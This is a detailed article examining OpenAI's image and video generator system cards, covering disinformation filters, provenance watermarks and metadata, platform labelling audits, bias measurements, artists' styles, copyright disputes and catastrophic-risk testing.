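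The 80% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 20 claims. If they were a random sample of such falsehoods, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Even at the low end, Sora 2 would usually comply. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) recounts that other misinformation researchers told the Guardian they had made videos of mass-shooting and bomb scares, and that Sora's safeguards were effectively "not real". That general judgement is too sweeping, since OpenAI's tests suggest that the filters stopped most videos in the categories it measured.

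NewsGuard's result differs from OpenAI's 95.52% because OpenAI measured how often its filters caught videos that its graders had already judged to violate a rule on political persuasion, while NewsGuard measured how often the model would illustrate a false claim. A video of officers leading a child away may contain no nudity, gore, public figure or slogan, so a filter would need information about whether the event had happened in order to flag it.

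Some videos also become deceptive only after they leave the product. The first Sora card gives the example of a protest scene, which could belong in a legitimate film or become disinformation if someone presents it as a current event. OpenAI considers it neither practical nor advisable to prevent every such video. For Sora 2, OpenAI also accepts that classifiers cannot easily detect some deceptive content, and it relies partly on labels that identify a video as AI-generated.

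## How can an image or video be traced back to OpenAI's generators?

The labels that OpenAI relies on for deceptive videos are a form of provenance, meaning evidence of where media came from and whether a machine made it. Provenance measures help people recognise a fake afterwards, but don't prevent anyone from making one. OpenAI has tried several methods, which fail in different ways.

### Metadata, watermarks and detectors

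OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, also called Content Credentials, to files its generators produce. The standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A record can include the tool that made the picture, the date and any later edits. Software protects the record by computing a hash of the picture and signing the record, including the hash, with a secret key. Anyone can then use a public certificate to check that OpenAI signed the record and that nobody has changed the record or the picture since.

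These records are hard to forge, so a valid OpenAI record is strong evidence that a picture came from OpenAI's tools. But they are easily lost. The record is stored in the file alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites discard it when someone uploads the file. A missing record is therefore almost no evidence that a picture came from somewhere else.

Viewers can spot a visible watermark, such as Sora's moving logo, without software. But people can crop it out or edit over it, and it is a nuisance to anyone who wants to use the video in a film.

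An invisible watermark is a signal in the pixels themselves, too faint to see. In a simple textbook version, the generator takes the picture's n pixel values x, measured from their average, and adds a secret pattern w of +1s and −1s with a small strength s:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + s · wᵢ

The detector knows the pattern. It multiplies each pixel by the matching value of w and takes the average:

(1/n) · Σ wᵢx′ᵢ = s + (1/n) · Σ wᵢxᵢ

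The last term is close to zero because the pattern is unrelated to the picture, so the pluses and minuses mostly cancel. Suppose a picture has a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 on a scale of 0 to 255. The last term would then typically be about 0.05, so a watermark of strength 1, which nobody would notice, would be 20 times as large. If only a quarter of the picture survived, the watermark would still be 10 times as large as the last term, provided the detector could line up the pattern with what was left.

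SynthID, the Google DeepMind system that OpenAI now uses, relies on trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but it also hides a faint signal in the picture. Enough editing can weaken such a signal, and reading it requires the detector.

A detection classifier learns to recognise traces that a particular generator leaves in its pictures, so it can work without a mark, but it can miss some of those pictures and wrongly flag ones the generator didn't make. A reverse search compares a suspicious video with a record of the videos the generator has made, so only a company that keeps such a record can run one.

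### The detector for DALL·E 3

The DALL·E 3 system card of 3 October 2023 mentions provenance only as future work. OpenAI was developing ways to detect images made by DALL·E 3 and exploring partnerships with the platforms that spread them. On 19 October, it announced a detection classifier.

OpenAI explained this choice in *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), a case study for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. OpenAI had considered metadata but thought even unsophisticated users could evade it, and few browsers and platforms displayed it. It had similar doubts about watermarks. A classifier could still work after someone cropped a picture or took a screenshot, but the public could use it only if OpenAI gave them access.

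OpenAI was wary of giving that access because its earlier detector for AI-written text had failed. It released the detector in January 2023, with warnings about its limits, and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy and concerns that people were relying on it for important decisions.

In early internal tests, the DALL·E 3 classifier was more than 99% accurate on unmodified pictures. It stayed above 95% after common changes such as cropping, resizing and compression. According to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the classifier caught about 98% of DALL·E 3's pictures and wrongly flagged less than about 0.5% of non-AI pictures. It also flagged about 5% to 10% of pictures from other companies' generators. OpenAI invited research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access to the classifier.

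The classifier's false alarms on other generators' pictures matter because it was meant to identify OpenAI's pictures, not AI pictures in general. Suppose a newsroom checked 10,000 pictures, of which 100 came from DALL·E 3, 900 from other generators and 9,000 from cameras. At the rates OpenAI reported, the classifier would flag 98 of the DALL·E 3 pictures, 45 to 90 from other generators and up to 45 photographs. If it flagged 45 photographs, only 42% to 52% of the flagged pictures would be OpenAI's, though at least 76% would be AI-generated.

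OpenAI also adopted metadata, though it had considered it too easy to evade. On 6 February 2024 it began adding C2PA records to DALL·E 3 images made on the web or through its API, with mobile users to follow by 12 February (Silicon Republic, 2024). OpenAI cautioned that metadata was no "silver bullet" and that most social media platforms removed it. Using metadata alongside the classifier still made sense, because a signed record rarely produces a false alarm and the classifier can work when the record is gone. In May, OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee.

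### From Sora to Images 2.5

The table lists each generator's provenance measures. They come from the system cards, except for the DALL·E 3 row and the public checker.

| Generator | C2PA metadata | Watermark | Other ways to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Added in February 2024 | None in the card | Classifier, for selected outside testers |
| Sora | On all files | Visible and moving, by default | Reverse video search, for OpenAI's staff |
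| GPT-4o image generation | Yes | None in the card | Internal tools |
| Sora 2 | On all files from OpenAI's own products | Visible and moving, on downloaded videos | Internal tools for video and audio |
| Images 2.0 | Yes | Invisible | Internal tools |
| Images 2.5 | Yes | Invisible (SynthID) | Public checker |

OpenAI built Sora's reverse video search for the staff who investigate misuse. Sora's system card doesn't explain how the search works, but it mentions research into "reverse embedding search tools". An embedding is a list of numbers like those CLIP produces for pictures, so OpenAI probably stores one for each video and looks for close matches. If OpenAI deletes the embeddings along with users' other Sora data, there will be nothing to compare a suspicious clip with.

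OpenAI let paying users download Sora videos without the visible watermark after artists in its early trial explained how the mark limited their work. The downloaded files still contained C2PA metadata, but an ordinary viewer would not see it. The exception helped filmmakers, but it also let any paying user get an unmarked video to pass off as real.

OpenAI's provenance commitments for Sora 2 covered only its own products, not videos made with other companies' software through its developer access. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that the developer version added neither the visible watermark nor the metadata. It also reports that OpenAI put invisible markers in Sora videos and claimed to detect them "with high accuracy", but did not share the detector. The Sora 2 card mentions internal detection tools but not these markers.

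Even videos from OpenAI's own products did not always have metadata. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that one ordinary way of saving a Sora video produced a copy without it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, reports instead that only videos downloaded without the visible watermark had metadata. The post describes one user's test, and the product may have changed between the two checks, but both results conflict with OpenAI's claim that all the files had metadata.

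In April 2026, OpenAI added an "imperceptible, robust, and content-specific watermark" for Images 2.0, but did not name the technology. A month later it announced that it was adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its API and its coding tool Codex. OpenAI does not explain whether SynthID was the April watermark or replaced it. The card for Images 2.5 names SynthID and describes it as a complement to the metadata.

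None of the cards gives a detection rate for any of these tools. OpenAI calls the Images 2.0 watermark robust but does not report how often it survives a screenshot, heavy compression or a crop, or how often the detector reports a watermark in an image that has none. The figures for the DALL·E 3 classifier appear to be the only accuracy results OpenAI has published for detecting its images, and OpenAI has since retired DALL·E 3.

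### Who can check a picture

Until May 2026, people outside OpenAI could read a picture's C2PA record with independent software, but if the record was missing, they had few other ways to trace the picture unless OpenAI had given them access to its classifier. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a public web page that checks uploaded pictures for a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark. OpenAI also completed C2PA's conformance process, which is meant to help platforms read OpenAI's records and pass them on.

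On 31 July, OpenAI extended the watermark and the checker to audio and let developers build the check into their own software. By November, OpenAI listed images, audio files and PDFs as supported by the checker, but not video. Someone who suspects a clip came from Sora can still use other software to look for a C2PA record, but can't use the public checker to look for an invisible watermark.

The developer version returns separate results for C2PA metadata and the watermark, according to OpenAI's *Content provenance*. It reports metadata as detected only if the signature is valid, OpenAI issued the record and the record includes an AI generation step. A screenshot of a ChatGPT picture might therefore have a detectable watermark but no metadata.

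If the checker finds neither signal, the picture could still come from an OpenAI model. Someone may have stripped the metadata and damaged the watermark, or the picture may come from an older OpenAI model. It could also come from another company's generator, which the checker does not cover.

A positive result is much stronger evidence, but it also has limits. OpenAI writes on a help page that errors are rare, but doesn't give a rate. It also warns that a match does not show that a picture is accurate, unedited or presented in the right context. The checker looks for signs that OpenAI's tools processed a file, which can include editing it. If a journalist used ChatGPT to brighten a real photograph of a flood, the result might contain a watermark, and someone could cite that watermark as proof that the flood never happened. OpenAI designed DALL·E 3's C2PA records to list edits, which could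 settle such a dispute, but only if the file still had its record.

The checker also can't identify the person who made a picture. OpenAI tells developers not to infer an account, a prompt or a creator from the result. OpenAI also limits how often they can use the tool and prohibits repeated queries aimed at evading the watermark. These restrictions address the risk that people trying to hide a picture's origin will use the public checker to see whether they have succeeded.

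### Do viewers see the labels?

Most people who come across a video on social media won't upload it to a checker. They depend on the platform to read the metadata and display a label.

In October 2025, The Washington Post confirmed that a Sora video had C2PA metadata identifying OpenAI, then posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube labelled the video, with the notice "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to open. One video can't show how often labelling fails, but the same result on all eight platforms suggests that metadata removal was widespread. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several large platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

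Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). That rate covers material from several companies' generators, not just OpenAI's.

The results had improved by March 2026. An Indicator journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

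OpenAI's material was labelled more often than these averages suggest. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of it correctly. LinkedIn also recognised Google's material but not Meta's, while Pinterest recognised Meta's but not Google's. Both platforms scored 67% because each recognised material from two of the three companies.

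The results differed because the platforms could read different kinds of metadata. LinkedIn read C2PA records but not the older type of tag that Meta used. Instagram seemed to read the older tag but not C2PA, which would explain its poor result. Pinterest could read both, but not the more complex C2PA records that Google produced. OpenAI's simpler records worked on more platforms. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both formats.

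These audits test files posted without any attempt to hide where they came from, but a person who wants to deceive viewers has a reason to remove the marks first. In an earlier trial, Indicator briefly posted a fake Sora video of a fire, without its visible watermark, on Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube. None of the platforms appears to have labelled it.

Sora's visible watermark proved easy to remove. Rubinson and Chomnalez reported that a free online tool removed it in about four minutes, leaving a slight blur that an unsuspecting viewer might not have noticed. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) found that removal tutorials had spread on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of Sora 2's release. There is no comparable public test of how well SynthID survives in OpenAI's pictures.

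Asking a chatbot is an unreliable way to check where a video came from. In a NewsGuard test described by The Decoder, ChatGPT failed to identify 7.5% of Sora videos that still had the visible watermark, and Grok failed to identify 30%. Gemini recognised them all. The 92% failure rate for ChatGPT in the article's headline appears to be for videos without the watermark. The Decoder also gave ChatGPT a video that contained C2PA metadata, and ChatGPT replied that there was none. It apparently judged the video by its visible content and did not read the metadata.

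### The laws on marking AI-generated media

When OpenAI published its first cards, marking AI-generated media was voluntary in the European Union and the United States. In July 2023, OpenAI and other companies had promised the White House that they would develop provenance systems, watermarks or both. New requirements took effect in the EU and California on 2 August 2026.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated, as far as is technically feasible. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this, with looser rules for art and satire. The European Commission published its guidelines on 20 July, less than two weeks before the article took effect (DLA Piper, 2026). Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide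 annual turnover, according to *Safer and more transparent AI* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

In *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (June 2026), OpenAI backed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content and asked that it stay flexible enough to allow for the limits of current techniques. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU on 5 October and attributes that step directly to the AI Act. It extended the checker to audio two days before the new requirements began, but does not give the same reason for doing so.

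California's AI Transparency Act also applies to companies that make generators. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* explains that both laws require these companies to give the public a standalone way to check whether their systems made or edited something. OpenAI's checker does this for images and audio. In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for such tools from 13 companies. They found detectors for six and fooled all but one.

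A person with a picture of unknown origin may also have to try several detectors, because OpenAI's covers only OpenAI's tools. Google, Meta and TikTok each offer their own, according to the association of European public broadcasters (EBU, 2026). OpenAI says it wants to support checks that work across companies.

Platforms could run these checks automatically, but RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees they will build in a detector for every kind of watermark. Individual users may have to run the checks themselves when the C2PA metadata is missing. Another California law, signed in October 2025, requires large platforms to make any provenance information in a file "conspicuously available" to users. That would address the failures the Washington Post found, but it can't help if someone removes a video's marks before posting it.

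## What do the cards say about bias, artists' styles and copyright?

A request for "a portrait of a veterinarian" breaks none of OpenAI's rules, but it leaves the vet's sex, age and race to the model. In the early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. The model also tended towards a Western point of view and conventional ideals of beauty. When asked for blind or deaf people, it often showed them with their eyes or ears covered.

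### Rewriting prompts for variety

OpenAI addressed the problem mainly by tuning ChatGPT's instructions for rewriting prompts, so that the rewritten prompts described more varied people when the user hadn't specified their appearance. A request for a vet might reach DALL·E 3 as a request for an elderly Korean man or a young Black woman examining a dog.

OpenAI compared six versions of this system. Some relied on ChatGPT's rewriting alone, and others had a second language model rewrite the prompt again. The scores combine accuracy on several tasks, and higher is better.

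| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| After tuning | 64.0 (released) | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, which improved about a fifth as much as the best one. It cites speed, simplicity and user experience, since a second rewrite makes people wait longer for each picture. The scores are useful only for comparing versions, so 64.0 does not mean the system handled 64% of prompts correctly. The scores are also based on the rewritten prompts, so they don't show how varied the finished pictures were.

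The rewriting had side effects. When one prompt described a kingdom of "tiny potato kings", an early version added a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman to the crowd of potatoes. Adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed the park as well as the man. Describing one person could also change how another looked. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, DALL·E 3 tended to make the violinist beside him Asian too, though the word "African" did not have the same effect.

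OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning and carry biases of its own. It also accepts that its choices may not match the population of any particular country. Choosing a default is difficult because several are reasonable. If half the nurses in a set of pictures were men, the set would be varied but would not look like the staff of most hospitals. A user in Nairobi may also expect different people from a user in Oslo.

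### How OpenAI measured bias in GPT-4o

OpenAI tested GPT-4o image generation for bias using vague prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. It ran each prompt 20 times and classified the people in the pictures by gender, race and skin tone. It then calculated how often each category appeared overall, and the share of prompts that each produced more than one category across its 20 runs.

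The second of these measures is easy to satisfy, because a prompt that produces 19 men and one woman counts as varied. OpenAI therefore also used Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a set of results is spread. On OpenAI's scale, 0 means that every result falls into one category and 1 means that all categories are equally common. The standard formula on that scale is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …) ÷ log₂ k

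where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each category and k is the number of categories. Suppose "a doctor" produces 18 men and two women. The shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and log₂ 2 is 1, so

H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47

Ten men and ten women would give 1, and 20 men would give 0.

The table shows the results for prompts that asked for one person.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
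|---|---|---|
| Shown as male | 86% | 79% |
| Shown as white | 90% | 67% |
| Shown with light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Prompts with more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Entropy for skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-4o is less biased than DALL·E 3 on all its metrics, while noting that no single demographic balance is correct. The improvement is clear for race, but most of it comes from the share of people shown as Black, which rose from 0% to 19%. The share shown as East Asian fell from 7% to 2%. Southeast Asian people and people with very dark skin each stayed at 0%.

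Gender balance improved less. The overall split was 79% men to 21% women, and the women must have been concentrated in certain prompts, because only 46% of prompts produced both men and women in 20 attempts. If each picture had had a 21% chance of showing a woman regardless of the prompt, about 99% of prompts would have produced both. This is what one would expect from a model that has learned to associate some jobs or moods with men and others with women.

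The entropy score fits this explanation. A single pool of pictures that was 79% male would have an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reports 0.27. It probably calculated the entropy for each prompt and averaged the results. This calculation is more useful because a generator that always drew male builders and female nurses could produce equal numbers of men and women overall and still score 0.

GPT-4o's pictures of groups were more balanced than its pictures of individuals. The people in the groups were 56% male, and every group prompt produced more than one gender and more than one race across its 20 attempts. But 64% of the people were white, nearly the same share as in the pictures of individuals.

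OpenAI also tested for the opposite error, in which a generator adds variety where it doesn't belong. The prompts included "the founding fathers", whose appearance is historically documented. GPT-4o matched the expected attributes 97% of the time, up from 92% for DALL·E 3. OpenAI describes the test as saturated, meaning that scores have little room left to improve. The test excludes prompts that explicitly ask for an inaccurate version, because the model should follow those requests.

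### Why DALL·E 3 looks mostly female in one card and mostly male in another

The DALL·E 3 system card reports that the model tends to draw women, but the GPT-4o addendum reports that 86% of the individuals DALL·E 3 draws are men. Both findings can be right, because they come from different prompts and probably different versions of the product.

The first finding is based largely on pictures that early users chose to make, and some of those users may have asked for women. OpenAI also counted each attribute once per picture, so a picture of one woman and five men counted equally towards both genders. The second finding comes from OpenAI's own list of vague prompts, which included jobs. People who want attractive portraits and people who want pictures of construction workers will get different mixes of people from the same model.

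OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions between the early trial and the release, and it may have changed them again before the 2025 comparison. It does not identify the version of DALL·E 3 it compared with GPT-4o. If the diversity instructions were still in place, they were not very effective, because 90% of the individuals in DALL·E 3's images were white. If OpenAI had removed them, it was comparing GPT-4o with a version of DALL·E 3 that lacked its main protection against bias.

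### Bias in the other generators

OpenAI has not published comparable measurements for its video models. Red teamers gave OpenAI their impressions of bias in the first Sora, but the card does not report them. Otherwise, the card discusses bias only in a short section on future work, where OpenAI promises to refine prompts and warns that "overcorrections can be equally harmful".

In March 2025, WIRED published its own test of Sora, based on hundreds of videos made from simple prompts. Pilots, chief executives and professors were men, while flight attendants, receptionists and childcare workers were women. An overall count of men and women would not show this pattern. Disabled people appeared in wheelchairs, and Sora had trouble showing a fat person running. WIRED's test did not use OpenAI's prompts or scores, so it can't show whether Sora was more or less biased than GPT-4o.

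In the GPT-4o addendum, OpenAI said it would use entropy and the share of varied results as "key metrics" for progress on gender. It planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, and it hoped eventually to tailor the people shown in response to vague requests to the user's location. But the cards for Sora 2, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 contain no bias measurements, so readers can't tell whether the plan worked. The Images 2.5 card has scores for hateful pictures, but these measure how well OpenAI stops forbidden content, not whether the generator draws every doctor as a white man, for example.

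On its safety website, OpenAI describes the Images 2.6 card as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. This summary does not mention bias, but it is short, and the card itself may still include a bias measurement.

### Living artists and Studio Ghibli

Image generators can imitate an artist whose name appears in the prompt. OpenAI responded in DALL·E 3 by refusing requests for the style of a living artist and keeping a blocklist of names. It allowed the styles of dead artists, and the card includes a "Picasso-inspired cat".

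OpenAI was less strict with Sora. When a user named a living artist, a language model was supposed to rewrite the prompt so that the user still received a video, but without the requested style. OpenAI defended imitation in general on the grounds that artists have long built on one another's work, but called the restriction a conservative choice while it learned how artists used the product. For GPT-4o image generation, OpenAI went back to refusing such requests and gave a similar reason.

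None of these cards reports how often the safeguards worked. As with public figures, users can get around a rule based on names, in this case by describing an artist's colours, brushwork and subjects. GPT-4o made this workaround easier by accepting pictures as input, and OpenAI does not explain whether the refusal applied when a user uploaded a painting and asked for another in the same style.

Within days of GPT-4o image generation's release in March 2025, users filled social media with family photographs and memes redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used an image in that style as his profile picture. The company said it blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles.

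One argument for this distinction is that a studio's style is the work of many people. Another is that copyright generally protects particular drawings and films, not a general way of drawing. But Miyazaki was alive, and many people think of the studio's style as his, so a user who couldn't ask for a picture in Miyazaki's style could get much the same result by naming his studio. Critics also recalled a 2016 documentary in which he reacted with disgust to a computer-generated animation.

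The distinction is easy to enforce, since a filter only has to tell a person's name from a company's. It is less convincing as protection for artists, because an illustrator who works alone gets some protection, while one whose work has defined a studio's look may get none. A rule about prompts also does not settle whether OpenAI could lawfully train on a studio's films.

### Copyright before and after Sora 2

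OpenAI covered copyright and trademarks in one paragraph of the DALL·E 3 card. It advised people to check pictures more carefully if they use them commercially, because prompts that refer to popular culture can produce characters or designs that belong to someone else. OpenAI refused or rewrote some of these prompts but admitted that it could not anticipate every case. Some everyday objects are so closely associated with a brand that the model may add the branding without being asked. The advice leaves much of the checking to users, who may not recognise a design they have never seen.

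The first Sora had more specific protections for intellectual property. OpenAI prohibited videos that infringed it and customised a language model to identify "third-party content", which presumably included characters and brands. OpenAI aimed for high precision, which often lowers recall, and published no score for either.

The Sora 2 card does not discuss copyright, which became one of the main subjects of dispute about the product. Its list of prohibited uses covers privacy, threats, fraud and the exploitation of minors, but leaves out intellectual property, which was on the first Sora's list. The omission doesn't mean that OpenAI permitted infringement.

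Shortly before the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was telling film studios and talent agencies that they would have to opt out to keep their characters from appearing. Living people, by contrast, had to opt in. Users were soon making videos of well-known cartoon and video-game characters.

On 3 October 2025, three days after the launch, Altman announced that rights holders would get more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for people. He said that many rights holders were interested in a new kind of fan fiction, and proposed sharing revenue with those who took part. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the large American studios, replied that OpenAI, not the rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement.

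The studios had the stronger argument about the default. A character can have copyright protection even when a general style does not. Small publishers might also never have heard of Sora, so they wouldn't know to opt out, and GPT-4o's opt-out for public figures had the same weakness. Altman's point about fan fiction is a good reason to offer licences, but an opt-in system allows them too. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora, but OpenAI closed the product less than five months later.

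In October 2025, a Japanese trade group whose members include Studio Ghibli objected to Sora 2's videos and asked OpenAI to stop training the model on its members' work without permission. It argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance. Controls on characters would not satisfy this demand, because they restrict what users can generate with a model already trained on that work.

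The cards give little information that would help settle such disputes. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on publicly available and licensed pictures but didn't give the proportions. For the first Sora, it listed web crawls, standard research datasets and a partnership with the stock-media company Shutterstock. For Sora 2 and Images 2.5, it described the sources only broadly, for example as information "publicly available on the internet", which can include film clips whose owners haven't agreed to their use in training.

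The cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't cover copyright or artists' styles, so readers can't tell from them whether ChatGPT still refuses to imitate living artists.

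## Were the generators tested for catastrophic risk?

OpenAI has published findings for three generators on whether they could help someone make weapons of mass destruction: DALL·E 3 in 2023, and Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 in 2026. It argued that the first Sora posed no significant risk of this kind. For GPT-4o image generation, it relied on tests it had already run on GPT-4o as a language model. The Sora 2 card does not discuss the question.

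In the table, "argument only" means that OpenAI gave a reason for expecting no significant risk but reported no test.

| Generator | Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy or AI self-improvement | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Red teaming; minimal risk | No mention | Argument only | No measurement |
| Sora | Argument only | Argument only | Argument only | Possible risk; no score |
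| GPT-4o image generation | No new tests | No new tests | No new tests | No new tests |
| Sora 2 | No mention | No mention | No mention | Score for filters only |
| Images 2.0 | Expert review; High-level safeguards | Argument only | Argument only | No longer a category |
| Images 2.5 | Below High; High-level safeguards anyway | Below High | Argument only | No longer a category |

### DALL·E 3: inaccurate weapons diagrams

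OpenAI published the DALL·E 3 card in October 2023, two months before the first version of its Preparedness Framework. But in July, OpenAI and six other companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to red-team major new models for biological, chemical and radiological weapons risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. The promise covered only models more powerful than those already released, and DALL·E 2 was the stated comparison for image generators. DALL·E 3 was a clear improvement on DALL·E 2, so the commitments applied to it.

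OpenAI covered most of that list. Red teamers tested DALL·E 3 for weapons risks and bias. OpenAI explains in a footnote that they did not focus on tool use or self-replication because the model "does not meaningfully alter the risk landscape" in those areas, which is reasonable for a system that turns written prompts into pictures. Neither the tests nor the footnote covers cyber capabilities. This gap probably made no practical difference, because a generator that could not reliably render text was unlikely to produce working attack code.

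Red teamers tried to obtain diagrams and visual instructions for making or acquiring chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found minimal risk. OpenAI says this is because the pictures were inaccurate, the system refused some requests, and an attacker would still need materials and laboratory equipment that export controls and licences make hard to get.

The card includes two of the pictures, both scientifically wrong. One is a cutaway drawing of an M139 bomblet, a small American munition designed to spread nerve agent, and the other is a molecule of the nerve agent tabun. The red teamers found errors in every science they tested (chemistry, biology and physics) and concluded that the model was unfit for such uses. The testers OpenAI thanks include Dan Kaszeta, a chemical weapons specialist, which gives the judgement some weight. But the card doesn't report the number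 of prompts, the error rate or how the testers decided that a picture was harmless.

The finding was likely to go out of date, because generators become more accurate and users find ways around refusals. Obtaining materials will stay difficult for longer, but that difficulty applies equally to instructions from a language model, and OpenAI still tests language models. The conclusion therefore depended largely on how badly DALL·E 3 drew scientific subjects in 2023.

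### Sora: three arguments and an unmeasured risk

In the Sora card of December 2024, OpenAI went through the four categories the framework had at the time. It had no evidence of significant risk from Sora in cybersecurity, model autonomy or weapons. It reasoned that such risks come mainly from models that use computers, work with scientific knowledge or make decisions on their own, all of which it considered beyond the scope of a video generator.

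This argument works well for cybersecurity and autonomy, since Sora could not break into a network or pursue a goal of its own. It is weaker for weapons, because viewers can learn how to assemble something by watching a video, even if the model that made the video has no scientific understanding. The card also describes Sora as a foundation for models that can "understand and simulate the real world". This is consistent with the argument, since simulating a falling glass requires much less knowledge than demonstrating a chemical synthesis. But OpenAI could have tested whether Sora's videos contained useful science, as it had with DALL·E 3's pictures.

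The card reports extensive red teaming for other risks. Testers in nine countries examined more than 15,000 generations from September to December 2024. OpenAI's list of subjects includes sexual content, violence, self-harm, illegal content and misinformation, but not weapons of mass destruction. The card does not say whether anyone tested for that risk, and a finding of "no evidence" is less reassuring if nobody did.

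OpenAI acknowledged that Sora could pose a persuasion risk through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering (tricking people into, for example, handing over money or a password). In response, it removed public figures' names from prompts and used provenance measures to help viewers recognise generated videos. It gave no risk level or score for how persuasive Sora's videos were.

OpenAI had measured persuasion only four months earlier, for GPT-4o as a language model. People read articles written by the model or talked to it about political topics, and OpenAI compared the change in their opinions with the change produced by professional writers' articles. GPT-4o was less persuasive overall but more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons, and OpenAI rated its text as just over the threshold for medium risk. It tested the model's voice separately and rated it as low risk.

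Researchers could have run a similar experiment on Sora by showing some people a Sora video, others a professionally made one and a third group nothing, then comparing their opinions. The recall and precision of the election filter in the Sora card measure how well the filter identified deceptive requests, not how much the resulting videos would have changed anyone's mind.

### GPT-4o image generation: a footnote and 25 examples

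OpenAI states in a footnote to the March 2025 addendum that launching GPT-4o image generation triggered no Preparedness evaluations beyond those it had originally run for GPT-4o. The framework then in force called for new evaluations when effective computing power more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI does not explain there how it applied this rule to a new type of output.

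There is a good argument for relying on the earlier tests. The image generator was part of GPT-4o and drew on the same knowledge, so if the model could not explain in words how to make a dangerous substance, being able to draw would not teach it how.

But a new type of output can change the risk. OpenAI had recognised this when it tested GPT-4o's text and voice separately for persuasion and gave them different ratings. A realistic fake photograph may persuade people in ways that an essay or a voice does not, and the original tests did not measure this. An accurate drawing can also show the layout of a weapon more clearly than several paragraphs of description.

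The addendum acknowledges the second problem. It lists instructional diagrams among the new abilities that bring new risks, and warns that without safety controls the model could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons". OpenAI addressed this with its ordinary content rules, which prohibit images that give advice or instructions on weapons, violent wrongdoing or other illicit activities such as theft, and then tested how well its safeguards enforced those rules.

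| Test of instructions for illicit activities | Examples | not_unsafe, blocking only | not_unsafe, with chat-model refusals | not_overrefuse, blocking only | not_overrefuse, with chat-model refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 25 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Automated red teaming | 309 | 0.972 | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.948 |

On a test of 25 examples, 25 correct results would score 1.000 and 24 would score 0.960. The human scores of 0.999 and 0.959 are each 0.001 lower, which rounding may explain. If so, the safeguards prevented every violation in the human test and wrongly refused one permitted request.

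Even a perfect result on 25 examples leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the safeguards fail on a share r of such requests. The chance of seeing no failures in 25 independent attempts is

(1 − r)²⁵

This falls to 5% when r is about 11%, so the human test is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in nine.

The automated test is larger, and its results look slightly worse. Adding chat-model refusals to blocking would have reduced forbidden outputs from about 9 to 7 and doubled wrongful refusals from about 8 to 16, if OpenAI calculated both scores over all 309 examples.

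Neither test measures catastrophic risk. Both group weapons with lesser crimes such as theft, so a diagram of how to pick a lock may count the same as one for making a nerve agent. The automated grader also checked whether a picture broke the rules, not whether its instructions would work, so a weapons diagram too inaccurate to use would still count as a failure of the filters.

### Persuasion leaves the framework

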